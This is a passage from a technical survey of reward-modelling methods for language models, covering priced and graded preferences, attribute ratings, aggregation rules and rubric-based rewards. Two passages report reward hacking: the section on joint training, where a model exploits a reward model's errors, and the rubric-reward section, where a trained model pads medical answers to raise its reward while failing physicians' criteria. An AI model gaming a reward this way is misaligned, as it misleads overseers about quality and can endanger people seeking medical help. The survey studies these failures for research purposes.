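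Amounts also help determine attribute weights if the developer knows the attribute scores. A pairwise label on the two bridge answers shows only that $4w_h - 3w_f > 0$, but a price of £2.10 gives $4w_h - 3w_f = 2.1$. Suppose the same annotator would pay £0.80 for an answer that leads by 1 point on honesty and 2 on fluency. The two equations have one solution, £0.60 for a point of honesty and £0.10 for a point of fluency. Real amounts would be noisy, and the pairs would still have to satisfy the rank condition, but the calculation doesn't depend on how people's choices vary.

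Whitfill and Slocum compared training on amounts with ordinary DPO in three experiments. In the first, the three-prompt test, training on amounts selected the labeller's preferred model more often. The two methods selected different models in only 48 of the 401 cases. The reported percentages imply that the labeller preferred the model selected by training on amounts in 32 of those, preferred the one selected by DPO in 4 and was indifferent in 12. The result is lopsided, but the labellers had put amounts on the individual answers before they chose between the models, so they may have just added up their own figures.

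In the second experiment, a reward model supplied the amounts and also graded the trained models. Training on amounts gave a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that amounts would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. However, these amounts contained no noise and measured the same reward used to grade the models.

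The third experiment used the human amounts to train a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
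| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, the results show losses on style and gains on substance. But both models ranked held-out pairs little better than chance, and the paper gives no error bars for these figures. The figures also depend heavily on $\beta$, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01 the first row becomes 50% against 65%, and at 0.25 both models score 34%, well below chance. Training on amounts did better on the amount-weighted measure at all three settings, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

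### Does money measure quality on one scale?

The proof assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to someone however much they have already spent, so that amounts for different prompts can be added together. This is plausible for small sums named by one person, but harder to defend across annotators, because a rich annotator may name larger amounts for the same improvement.

Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. The correction assumes that every labeller saw pairs of similar importance. Suppose one labeller sees many dangerous errors and gives amounts with a standard deviation of £5, while another sees mostly style flaws and gives amounts with a standard deviation of £1. A £10 error in the first batch and a £2 style flaw in the second both become 2. Each training pair had only one labeller, so there was no second judgement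 that could reveal the mistake.

The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite experiments in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly, but those payments were for goods the buyer could use. A labeller who prices a correction to someone else's drug dose has to imagine being the patient. Some labellers also gave their valuations as multiples of a reference improvement instead of in money, and CardinalPrefs combines both kinds of answer.

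If prices measure a single quantity, they have to add up. Someone who would pay £1 to move from answer C to B and £2 to move from B to A should pay £3 to move from C to A. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) developed tests of this kind for amounts that language models state on a person's behalf. In one test, the gap between the amounts for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' judgements. People may be more consistent, but a developer who uses a model to generate prices can't assume that those prices fit one scale.

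### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Some developers already ask annotators how strong their preferences are, then discard much of that information. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 chose between four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". In training, Meta treated the top two levels as the same and discarded pairs rated at the lower two.

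Liu and colleagues would keep every pair and turn its grade into a number $z$, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is

$$-z\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-(1-z)\log\sigma(r_2-r_1).$$

They assume that the average grade equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. To make this more likely, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

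If annotators can report ties or grade how strongly they prefer an answer, a developer can get the same precision from fewer labels. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. Labels of 0 and 1 then have a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also report a tie, scored as 0.5, and 60% say "better" and 40% say "same", the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06. With five levels it can fall to 0.01. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, finer grades produced more accurate reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and including some ties also helped.

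They also prove that graded and ungraded labels give every reward model the same loss on average over unlimited data. In this theory, grades therefore only measure win rates with less noise. Like win rates, they cannot show whether correcting dangerous medical advice matters more than correcting a spelling mistake.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues instead treat the grade as the size of the improvement. Annotators called the winner slightly better ($m=1$), better ($m=2$) or much better ($m=3$), and the researchers tried two losses:

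$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m), \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(r_c-r_r).$$

The margin loss trains the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the grade is higher. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating the pair $m$ times. When the two answers start with equal scores, the margin loss pushes them apart 1.3 times as hard for a "much better" pair as for a "slightly better" one, and the scaled loss pushes three times as hard. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the recorded winner, the margin loss scored 91.5%, the same as plain pairwise labels, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. The developers chose the factor of three without asking annotators whether one "much better" was worth three "slightly betters".

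Wang and colleagues added preference strength directly to DPO, and it made almost no difference. On Arena-Hard, the plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, all below the starting model's 55.7. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model reached 85.0, so the training algorithm mattered far more than the choice of loss.

### Grades that differ between annotators

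The usual objection to asking annotators how strongly they prefer one response is that their answers are noisy. Before any filtering, agreement between annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three were still more than two steps apart. They also dropped the 22% whose average judgement rounded to zero. After this filtering, agreement rose to 0.878.

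Some of that increase comes from removing careless work, but filtering for agreement would raise agreement whatever caused the disputes. Annotators are also likely to split when attributes conflict, and those pairs give the most information about trade-offs. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the learner that discarded undecided cases estimated the attribute weights worst.

Grades can also depend on who manages the annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators from two firms for a larger dataset of 40,476 pairs. The first firm's annotators mostly called the winner "better", while the second firm's hedged more, and their judgements averaged close to a tie. The researchers suggest that the firms may have trained people differently or that the second firm's prompts were easier. If training is the reason, the scaled loss would unintentionally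 give the first firm's judgements about twice the influence of the second's.

*ResponseRank* avoids comparing one person's grades with another's. It uses a signal of strength only to put comparisons in order:

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means the same thing within each group, for example by annotator.
2. Sort each group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Add a dummy comparison with a lead of 0 at the bottom.
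4. Train the reward model to make this order probable.

For two comparisons with predicted leads $s_1$ and $s_2$, the first being the stronger preference, the probability of the order is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

The observed order has a probability of 49% with leads of 2 and 1, and 22% with leads of 1 and 2. The reward model therefore learns to assign the larger lead to the stronger preference. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

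The researchers tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers judged pairs of chatbot answers, with four judgements per pair. They measured the change in accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Signal of strength | Gain over the Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points (p = 0.41) |
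| Response time | No improvement |

Response times may have failed because annotators were also writing reasons and rating attributes while being timed. Agreement worked best, matching the baseline's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But it requires four annotators per pair and is itself a summary of ordinary pairwise labels. The experiment did not include the soft-label loss proposed by Liu and colleagues, which could use the same vote shares, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the ranking step.

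### When grades fix the scale of a prompt

Pairwise labels leave each prompt's scores with an unknown multiplier, and Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out when grades can determine it. They assign a known margin $m$ to each grade and a scale $q$ to each prompt, and replace the winner's lead in the logistic formula with

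$$\frac{r_c-r_r-m}{q}.$$

Known margins determine $q$ unless we can assign each answer a number so that the differences between the numbers equal all the margins. Suppose $q$ is 1, A leads B by 2, B leads C by 2, and A leads C by 4. Assigning 4 to A, 2 to B and 0 to C gives these margins, so they don't determine $q$.

| Margins for A–B, B–C and A–C | Value of the formula | Other leads and scale that give the same values |
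|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | Leads of 3, 3 and 6 with $q=2$ |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3 | None |

The grades in the first row add up, as a careful annotator's might, so the model can fit them by adjusting the answers' scores, and they don't help determine the scale. The scale can be inferred from the discrepancy in the second row, where the grades don't add up.

Even this requires at least two comparisons per prompt. Khorasani and colleagues found that none of the 6,765 training prompts in HelpSteer2 met this condition, and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 did, leaving aside records that compare an answer with itself. The theorem also assumes that "slightly better" means the same difference in reward on every prompt, which is close to assuming what a developer would want to find out.

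They therefore trained a small network to predict the scale from the prompt, which pools information across prompts. They used this network to train a model with 8 billion parameters and had a reward model judge its answers to 800 prompts.

| Training method | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Strength margins | 54.8% |
| Strength margins and a correction for length | 56.6% |
| Strength margins, a correction for length and a learned scale | 65.3% |
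| SimPO, which corrects for length but ignores strength | 58.9% |

Strength margins alone helped little, winning only 50.6% of the time in a 1-billion-parameter model. The learned scale helped more, but Khorasani and colleagues warn that it may reflect errors in the preliminary models used to fit it as well as real differences between prompts.

They also tested whether grades carry information by hiding one annotator's judgement of a HelpSteer3 pair and predicting it from the others. When the others agreed on a winner, the hidden annotator chose the same one 96.4% of the time if they had graded the preference as weak, and 100% of the time if they had graded it as stronger. The 100% result follows from how the dataset's creators filtered it. They had removed every pair in which the three remaining judgements were more than two steps apart on a scale from −3 to 3. If two annotators averaged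 2 or more in one direction and a third chose the other answer, the pair would have been removed.

### A near-tie between ratings and comparisons

Attribute ratings seem the most direct solution because they show developers how the answers differ. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated each of two answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before comparing them. This let Wang and colleagues (2024) train reward models on both kinds of judgement about the same answers. They trained the ratings-based models to minimise the squared error in each predicted rating.

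| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain pairwise labels | 91.5% |
| Pairwise labels scaled by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairwise labels scaled by strength | 93.7% |

These results are evidence against the case for richer labels. Training on five attribute scores per answer improved the reward model by only 0.9 points over plain pairwise labels, and did slightly worse than training on helpfulness scores alone. If pairwise labels lacked something essential, the five scores should have produced a clearly better model. Comparisons that also recorded the strength of preference came within 0.3 points of the best ratings, a difference that chance alone could produce with about 3,000 test pairs.

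Using both ratings and preferences worked better than using either alone, and cut the error rate by about a quarter compared with plain labels. The two kinds of data contain somewhat different information. Preference strength correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, but annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness ratings were equal.

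Wang and colleagues found that training on annotators' written explanations did not help. A model trained on them to write a comparison of the two answers before naming the winner scored 88.1%, while the same kind of model trained to name only the winner scored 90.0%. The dataset had fewer than 7,000 tasks and the explanations followed no fixed format, so more structured explanations might work better.

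RewardBench probably cannot detect better trade-offs between attributes. Reward models with very different trade-off rates could pick the same winners in its pairs, such as a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, or a refusal and a compliant answer to an unsafe request. The benchmark also does not compare the value of improvements across prompts, such as correcting a date in one answer and improving a letter in another, so multiplying all of a reward model's scores for one prompt by ten would not change its result. The near-tie shows that ratings and comparisons train a model to order answers about equally well, which is enough for picking the best of several answers to one prompt. It is much weaker evidence about conflicts between attributes or between prompts.

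The overall score can also hide differences between categories. The model trained on plain pairwise labels scored 97.9% on reasoning and 90.5% on safety, while the one trained on helpfulness ratings scored 95.8% and 94.6%.

In 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference* described RewardBench as no longer relevant for comparing the best reward models, because top scores exceeded 95% and the format of some answers gave away whether they were correct. In mathematics, for example, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones did not. The paper instead used two harder benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, on which its best models scored 82.4% and 73.7%. But it collected only graded comparisons and short written reasons, so it could not repeat the matched comparison with ratings on the harder benchmarks.

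### One impression behind every rating

When one person rates an answer on five attributes in one sitting, a good overall impression can raise all five scores. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and it would undermine the main advantage of attribute ratings.

Suppose an annotator's overall impression is 4 out of 5 for the honest bridge answer and 2 out of 5 for the fluent one, and each rating they record is halfway between the true score and that impression.

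| | True scores, honest answer against fluent answer | Recorded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 5 against 1 | 4.5 against 1.5 |
| Fluency | 2 against 5 | 3 against 3.5 |

The honest answer's lead in honesty shrinks from 4 points to 3, but its deficit in fluency falls from 3 points to 0.5. The conflict has nearly disappeared from the data, although the annotator noticed it. Across many pairs, the attributes would also seem correlated, which makes their weights hard to separate.

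High correlations between ratings do not prove that this has happened, because a capable model may write answers that are good in every respect. A developer could check by assigning each attribute to a different annotator and seeing whether the correlations fall. That would cost several times as much, since each annotator would have to read both answers.

### Asking which attribute decided

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) keep the overall comparison and also ask annotators which option is better on each feature and which features mattered to their choice. Their training loss adds a Bradley–Terry term for each feature to the usual term for the overall choice.

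The answer to the second question also lets them create new labels. If an annotator doesn't mention a feature, the method assumes it did not matter, swaps its values between the two options and keeps the same winner. Suppose an annotator prefers an answer with honesty 5 and fluency 5 to one with honesty 1 and fluency 2, and says that honesty decided it. Any positive attribute weights would fit that choice, so it doesn't show how the annotator trades honesty against fluency. The swap creates the informative bridge comparison, in which an answer with honesty 5 and fluency 2 beats one with honesty 1 and fluency 5. But the annotator never made that comparison, and may not have mentioned fluency only because it favoured the same answer.

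Peng and colleagues tested the questions on three groups of 12 people. Each person answered 30 queries comparing pictures of mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour and smell. Reward models trained on both kinds of extra answer became accurate after fewer comparisons than those trained on overall choices alone, and the advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The method also did better in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 converted people's written descriptions into a list of relevant features.

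People who answered only the feature-by-feature questions took longer and were more frustrated than those who just picked a mushroom. Those who also described what mattered did not differ significantly from the simple comparison group in time or frustration. This is surprising because they had more to do, but groups of 12 are too small to rule out a real increase.

Peng and colleagues taught these participants a formula for tastiness and asked them to apply it rather than their own tastes, so the fixed weights that a developer would hope to find existed by design. The study shows that people can communicate weights they already know. The method also has to swap one feature while leaving the rest unchanged, and Peng and colleagues mention toxicity as an attribute that would be hard to swap between two pieces of writing. A developer with numerical attribute scores could swap the scores instead,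 but a reward model that reads the text would need new answers that reflect the swap.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

All these formats concern two options for the same task. Sun and colleagues propose that annotators also compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to a different prompt. The loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, except that each answer is scored with its own prompt.

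Sun and colleagues' main argument is that annotators label pairs more accurately when the two answers come from different prompts. A model's answers to one prompt are often similar in quality, so annotators make many mistakes comparing them. In one example, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies as much between prompts as individual answers vary within a prompt, the formula behind that figure gives 72.5% for pairs from different prompts. They prove that this kind of improvement holds for a broad class of score distributions.

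They tested the idea with six language models and 40,000 labels per run, using a reward model in place of annotators. Each newly trained reward model then chose the best of 500 answers. Those trained on comparisons across prompts chose better answers on average. The advantage was greatest when the two answers to each prompt were the middle-ranked of ten, and it mostly disappeared when they were the best and the worst. Randomly chosen pairs resembled the middle-ranked ones, so comparisons across prompts might also improve ordinary datasets.

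Comparisons across prompts could in principle also show how much an improvement matters. Suppose an annotator ranks answers to two prompts together, from best to worst: the true date, the good letter, the stiff letter, the invented date. Both letters rank between the two dates, so replacing the invented date with the true one must be a larger improvement than replacing the stiff letter with the good one. Sun and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because choosing the best of 500 answers to one prompt depends only on the order of those answers.

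It is also unclear what a person would mean by saying that a correct date in response to one prompt is better than a good letter in response to another. Preferences between models do not determine the answer, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change which model a developer should prefer. The simulated annotator could always answer because a reward model gives every text a score. A person would need some other standard, such as how satisfied each user would be.

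A developer could avoid this difficulty by asking annotators whether getting the true date instead of the invented one matters more than getting the good letter instead of the stiff one. *ResponseRank* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings determine the reward apart from its zero point and unit. Annotators would not need to name a price or share a rating scale, but they would have to read four answers for each judgement.

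## How can several attribute scores be combined into one reward?

Reinforcement learning optimizes a single number, so a developer with separate scores for honesty, instruction following and fluency needs a rule for combining them, usually a weighted sum. The scores do not determine the weights, because rating an answer 5 for honesty and 2 for fluency does not show how much of one quality people would trade for the other.

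### An answer that no weights will choose

Suppose a model can give one of three answers, whose scores for honesty and fluency are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If honesty has weight $w$ and fluency has weight $1-w$, the totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. At least one of $w$ and $1-w$ is always 0.5 or more, so the third answer never has the highest total. It is still Pareto-optimal, because neither of the others scores at least as high on both attributes.

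Someone might reasonably prefer the third answer, which is tolerable on both attributes, to an answer that fails completely on one. A minimum rule selects the third answer because it scores each answer by its worst attribute. A threshold rule can also select it. The one in the table discards answers below a required level of honesty and ranks the rest by fluency.

| Answer | Equal weights | Minimum | Fluency, if honesty is at least 0.3 | Fluency, if honesty is at least 0.5 |
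|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 (wins) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | Discarded | Discarded |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 (wins) | 0.4 (wins) | Discarded |

The developer now has to choose a threshold instead of a weight, and the last two columns show that this choice matters just as much. The minimum rule has no explicit threshold or weight, but it assumes that 0.4 for honesty is as bad as 0.4 for fluency. Under this rule, an answer scoring 0.4 for honesty and 0.5 for fluency beats one scoring 0.3 for honesty and 0.9 for fluency. If a stricter judge halved every fluency score, the second answer would win.

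A good defence of the weighted sum is that a model that gave the first and second answers equally often would average 0.5 on both attributes, which is better than the third answer's 0.4. A developer who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing by ignoring the third answer. But each user receives only one answer, and under this policy that answer always scores 0 on one of the attributes. To protect individual users, a developer has to apply the minimum rule to each answer before averaging, rather than to the averages.

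*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that this limit of fixed weights matters in practice, because a language model's parameters affect its attributes in nonlinear ways. The paper instead changes the weights during training, which gave better results on the competing objectives in fewer steps. This lets a developer reach more of the possible compromises, but someone still has to decide which one is best.

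### Equal weights with unequal influence

Attributes may not have equal influence even when they are deliberately given equal weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judge models that score an answer by how much more likely they are to output "yes" than "no" when asked whether it meets a criterion. The paper defines a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

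With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore had about two and a half times the influence of one equally far below it.

Fan and colleagues' method limits how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers. They also tried rescaling the scores, using the correct labels, so that every criterion had the same gain, but this made the rankings worse. The share of answer groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This happened partly because a small gain often means that the judge's scores barely separate good answers from bad ones, and dividing by a small number magnifies the errors in those scores.

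In these tests, the correct order depended only on how many criteria each answer met. The results therefore concern how to count criteria accurately when they all matter equally, and a developer would still need other evidence that the criteria are equally important.

### Learning the combination from overall scores

A developer can also fit the aggregation rule to data. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten language-model judges, each with written instructions for scoring one attribute from 0 to 4. The attributes included truthfulness, harmlessness, clarity, conciseness and creativity.

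They tried two functions for combining the ten scores. One, a generalised additive model, passes each score $s_j$ through its own fitted curve $g_j$ and adds the results:

$$f(s_1,\dots,s_{10}) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} g_j(s_j).$$

Curves that flatten as scores rise can favour balanced answers. If both curves were square roots, the answer scoring (0.4, 0.4) would get 1.26 and the other two would get 1. But the value of one attribute still can't depend on the level of another. The second function, a small neural network, allows that dependence.

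Sprejer and colleagues used 2,000 UltraFeedback examples. For each, they randomly picked one of 14 characters, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive. The target was an overall score from a language model playing that character. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that a method explains.

| Method | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of ten judges | 0.498 |
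| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

A linear fit gave more than half of the improvement over the plain average. The neural network did barely better than the additive model, so there is little sign here that the value of one attribute depended on another. Disagreement between the characters limited accuracy more than the choice of function did. The additive model's $R^2$ rose to 0.695 when it predicted the average score of all 14 characters.

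Learned rules were also less affected by badly calibrated judges. When Sprejer and colleagues made judges systematically harsher or more generous, the plain average lost up to 40% of its $R^2$, while the learned rules' $R^2$ changed little.

All of this evidence concerns predicting one model's scores from other models' scores. Sprejer and colleagues had no human labels, and they acknowledge that this makes the test somewhat circular.

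Fitting the rule to overall judgements also brings back the original identification problem, because scoring the attributes does not make them vary independently. Using curves makes the problem harder, because the additive model then has five to ten coefficients per judge, or 50 to 100 quantities to estimate instead of ten.

When the judges were ranked by fitted importance, truthfulness came near the top, while honesty and harmlessness came near the bottom. Honesty may have ranked low because the characters cared little about it, or because truthful answers were usually honest too and the fit attributed the influence of both to truthfulness. And if nearly all the answers were harmless, the fit could not measure how much harmlessness mattered. A developer who dropped the low-ranked judges to save money might therefore remove the only check on dangerous answers.

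### Training on comparisons and ratings together

Pairwise labels are plentiful, while good attribute ratings are scarce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one reward model on both. The model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, $f(x,y)$. A pairwise head, which is a set of weights $w_S$, turns this list into one overall score. An attribute head, $W_M$, turns the same list into a score for each attribute. Training minimises the sum of two average losses:

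$$-\log\sigma\big(w_S\cdot[f(x,y_c)-f(x,y_r)]\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert W_M f(x,y)-a\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ lists the ratings an answer received. The first loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is the squared error in the predicted ratings. The two datasets need not share any prompts or answers.

Zhang and colleagues expect that training both heads on a shared list will improve each one. Training on ratings keeps details about separate attributes in the list, so the pairwise head is less likely to rely on a superficial cue such as length. Training on many comparisons makes good answers easier to tell from bad ones using the list, a distinction the attribute head could not learn as well from a small set of ratings.

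They offer two theorems in support. The first is that, with enough data, joint training reduces the error of both heads. The second is that an answer's average attribute score is at least $c\,r_S-\varepsilon$, where $r_S$ is its overall score. The second theorem is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the two kinds of score are not negatively related overall, and it allows $c$ to be zero. It also bounds only the average, so an answer with a high overall score could still score very low on honesty.

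The experiments are more persuasive. The table gives RewardBench scores for a model with 2 billion parameters. The attribute head's score for an answer is the unweighted average of its predicted ratings.

| Training data | Head | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 ratings | Pairwise | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| | Attribute | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback ratings | Pairwise | 68.2 | 72.8 |
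| | Attribute | 50.6 | 63.6 |

With a 7-billion-parameter model and the smaller datasets, the attribute head improved from 66.0 to 79.9, but the pairwise head beat the best competing method by only 1.3 to 1.5 points. Some of the improvement may come from training on two datasets instead of one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could exploit the reward model's mistakes. They used each reward model to select answers or train the language model, then graded the resulting answers with a larger reward model. With an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the larger model's grades eventually fell in some tests even as the score being optimised rose. With joint training, both kept rising. Using the pairwise head alone worked about as well as averaging the two heads, which suggests that the ratings helped mainly by improving the shared list.

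Joint training can therefore help a reward model detect attributes, but the pairwise labels still determine how much each attribute counts toward the overall score. For their best results, Zhang and colleagues combined the attribute scores using weights that a small network computes for each prompt, and they trained this network on pairwise labels too. With these weights, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0, against 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings.

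### Criteria written for one prompt

Honesty and fluency are broad attributes, and what they require depends on the question. A rubric instead lists specific criteria for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and label them by importance. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and warnings about pitfalls 0.9. A judge model checks whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

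They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall and required no numerical weights. But the trade-offs then depend on the judge, and *JudgeProfile* found that different models weigh attributes differently.

Adding up criteria can rank an answer with an invented date above an honest one. Suppose a rubric for the bridge question gives a weight of 3 to "does not state an unsupported date" and a weight of 1 to each of four easier criteria, such as "reads smoothly" and "offers further help". An honest but clumsy answer that meets only the first criterion gets 3 out of 7, while a fluent answer that invents a date but meets the other four gets 4.

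Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, combine a weighted sum with a threshold rule to prevent this. Their system trains a model to answer questions about images:

1. Several models draft a rubric for each question, and another step merges the drafts. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3 and counts as either essential or additional.
2. The model in training writes 32 answers. A judge gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, three times over, and the system keeps the median.
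3. The system adds up the weighted scores and looks for pairs that differ by at least 5 points.
4. The better answer in a pair may fall short on at most one essential criterion, and then only by half a point. The worse answer must fail an essential criterion outright or get half credit on at least two.
5. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.

Yu and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

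| Version | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 61.01 |
| Pairs chosen at random from those at least 5 points apart | 60.76 |
| Pairs with the smallest permitted difference | 59.96 |
| No limit on reusing the same answer | 59.34 |
| One round of training instead of three | 59.27 |
| No special rule for essential criteria | 58.36 |

Removing the rule for essential criteria hurt results the most. Choosing pairs with the largest difference in total score gave almost the same results as choosing pairs at random. In this system, the threshold therefore contributed more than the finer details of the weighted sum. However, DPO never receives the criterion scores, which Yu and colleagues list as a limitation.

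### When easy criteria make up for a serious failure

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the effect of training a model directly on a weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, using two scores. Coverage is the share of credit earned on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an urgent referral clearly.

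Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The researchers explained this by editing the original model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. A model can therefore increase its reward more by adding easy material than by getting the main decision right.

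ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Suppose a group contains a critical criterion that the model meets 20% of the time and an easy one that it meets 90% of the time, each with a weight of 1. If the scores are simply added, a small improvement on either criterion raises the expected credit by the same amount. If both must be met, and the model meets them independently, the expected credit is $2\times p_{\text{critical}}\times p_{\text{easy}}$, so a small improvement on the critical criterion raises it 4.5 times as much as the same improvement on the easy one.

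| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the aggregation rule helped, but changing the weights did not. One overall rating and a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit both worked just as well as the all-or-nothing rule. None of these three methods scores each criterion separately and then adds up the results.

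None of them restored the original model's appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so extra material still raises the reward, and its answers were more than three times as long as the original model's. Fine-tuning on example answers, without any reward, scored much higher on appropriateness (66.3) and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. But it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left accuracy almost unchanged. A language model, not clinicians, graded the answers for both appropriateness and coverage.

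The harm also depends on the task. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and raised it by 16 points in creative and other writing.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. It treats each criterion as an exam question that reveals something about a single underlying quality $\theta$. In the standard two-parameter version, the chance of meeting criterion $j$ is

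$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta-b_j)\big),$$

where $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ measures how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. Criteria with a larger $a_j$ count for more in the estimate of $\theta$. This scored 1.7 points higher on average than standard GRPO training. But the weights now show how well a criterion tracks overall quality, not how much anyone cares about it. The method also assumes that all the criteria point towards the same quality, which is a poor description of answers that gain fluency by giving up honesty.

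### Who chooses the criteria and the weights?

For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions, experts in finance and law wrote the criteria and gave each a whole-number weight from −10 to 10. A second expert then said whether they agreed with each criterion. The weights record considered judgements about importance, but only those of a few specialists, and collecting them for every training prompt would be expensive.

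Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by a model. Training on the physicians' rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics the model wrote from reference answers and 32.0% for rubrics it wrote without them. A model can apparently turn an expert's answer into useful criteria, but does less well when it must also determine what a good answer contains.

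*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) tries to broaden the choice of criteria by asking models to write them from different points of view, such as a linguist's and an AI researcher's. Another prompt merges the lists, removing duplicates and contradictions, and describes some criteria as artefacts of one perspective. This makes the final rubric more consistent. But if a linguist wants brevity and a researcher wants every caveat, the contradiction reflects a real trade-off, and deleting it leaves the reward without a rule for balancing the two.

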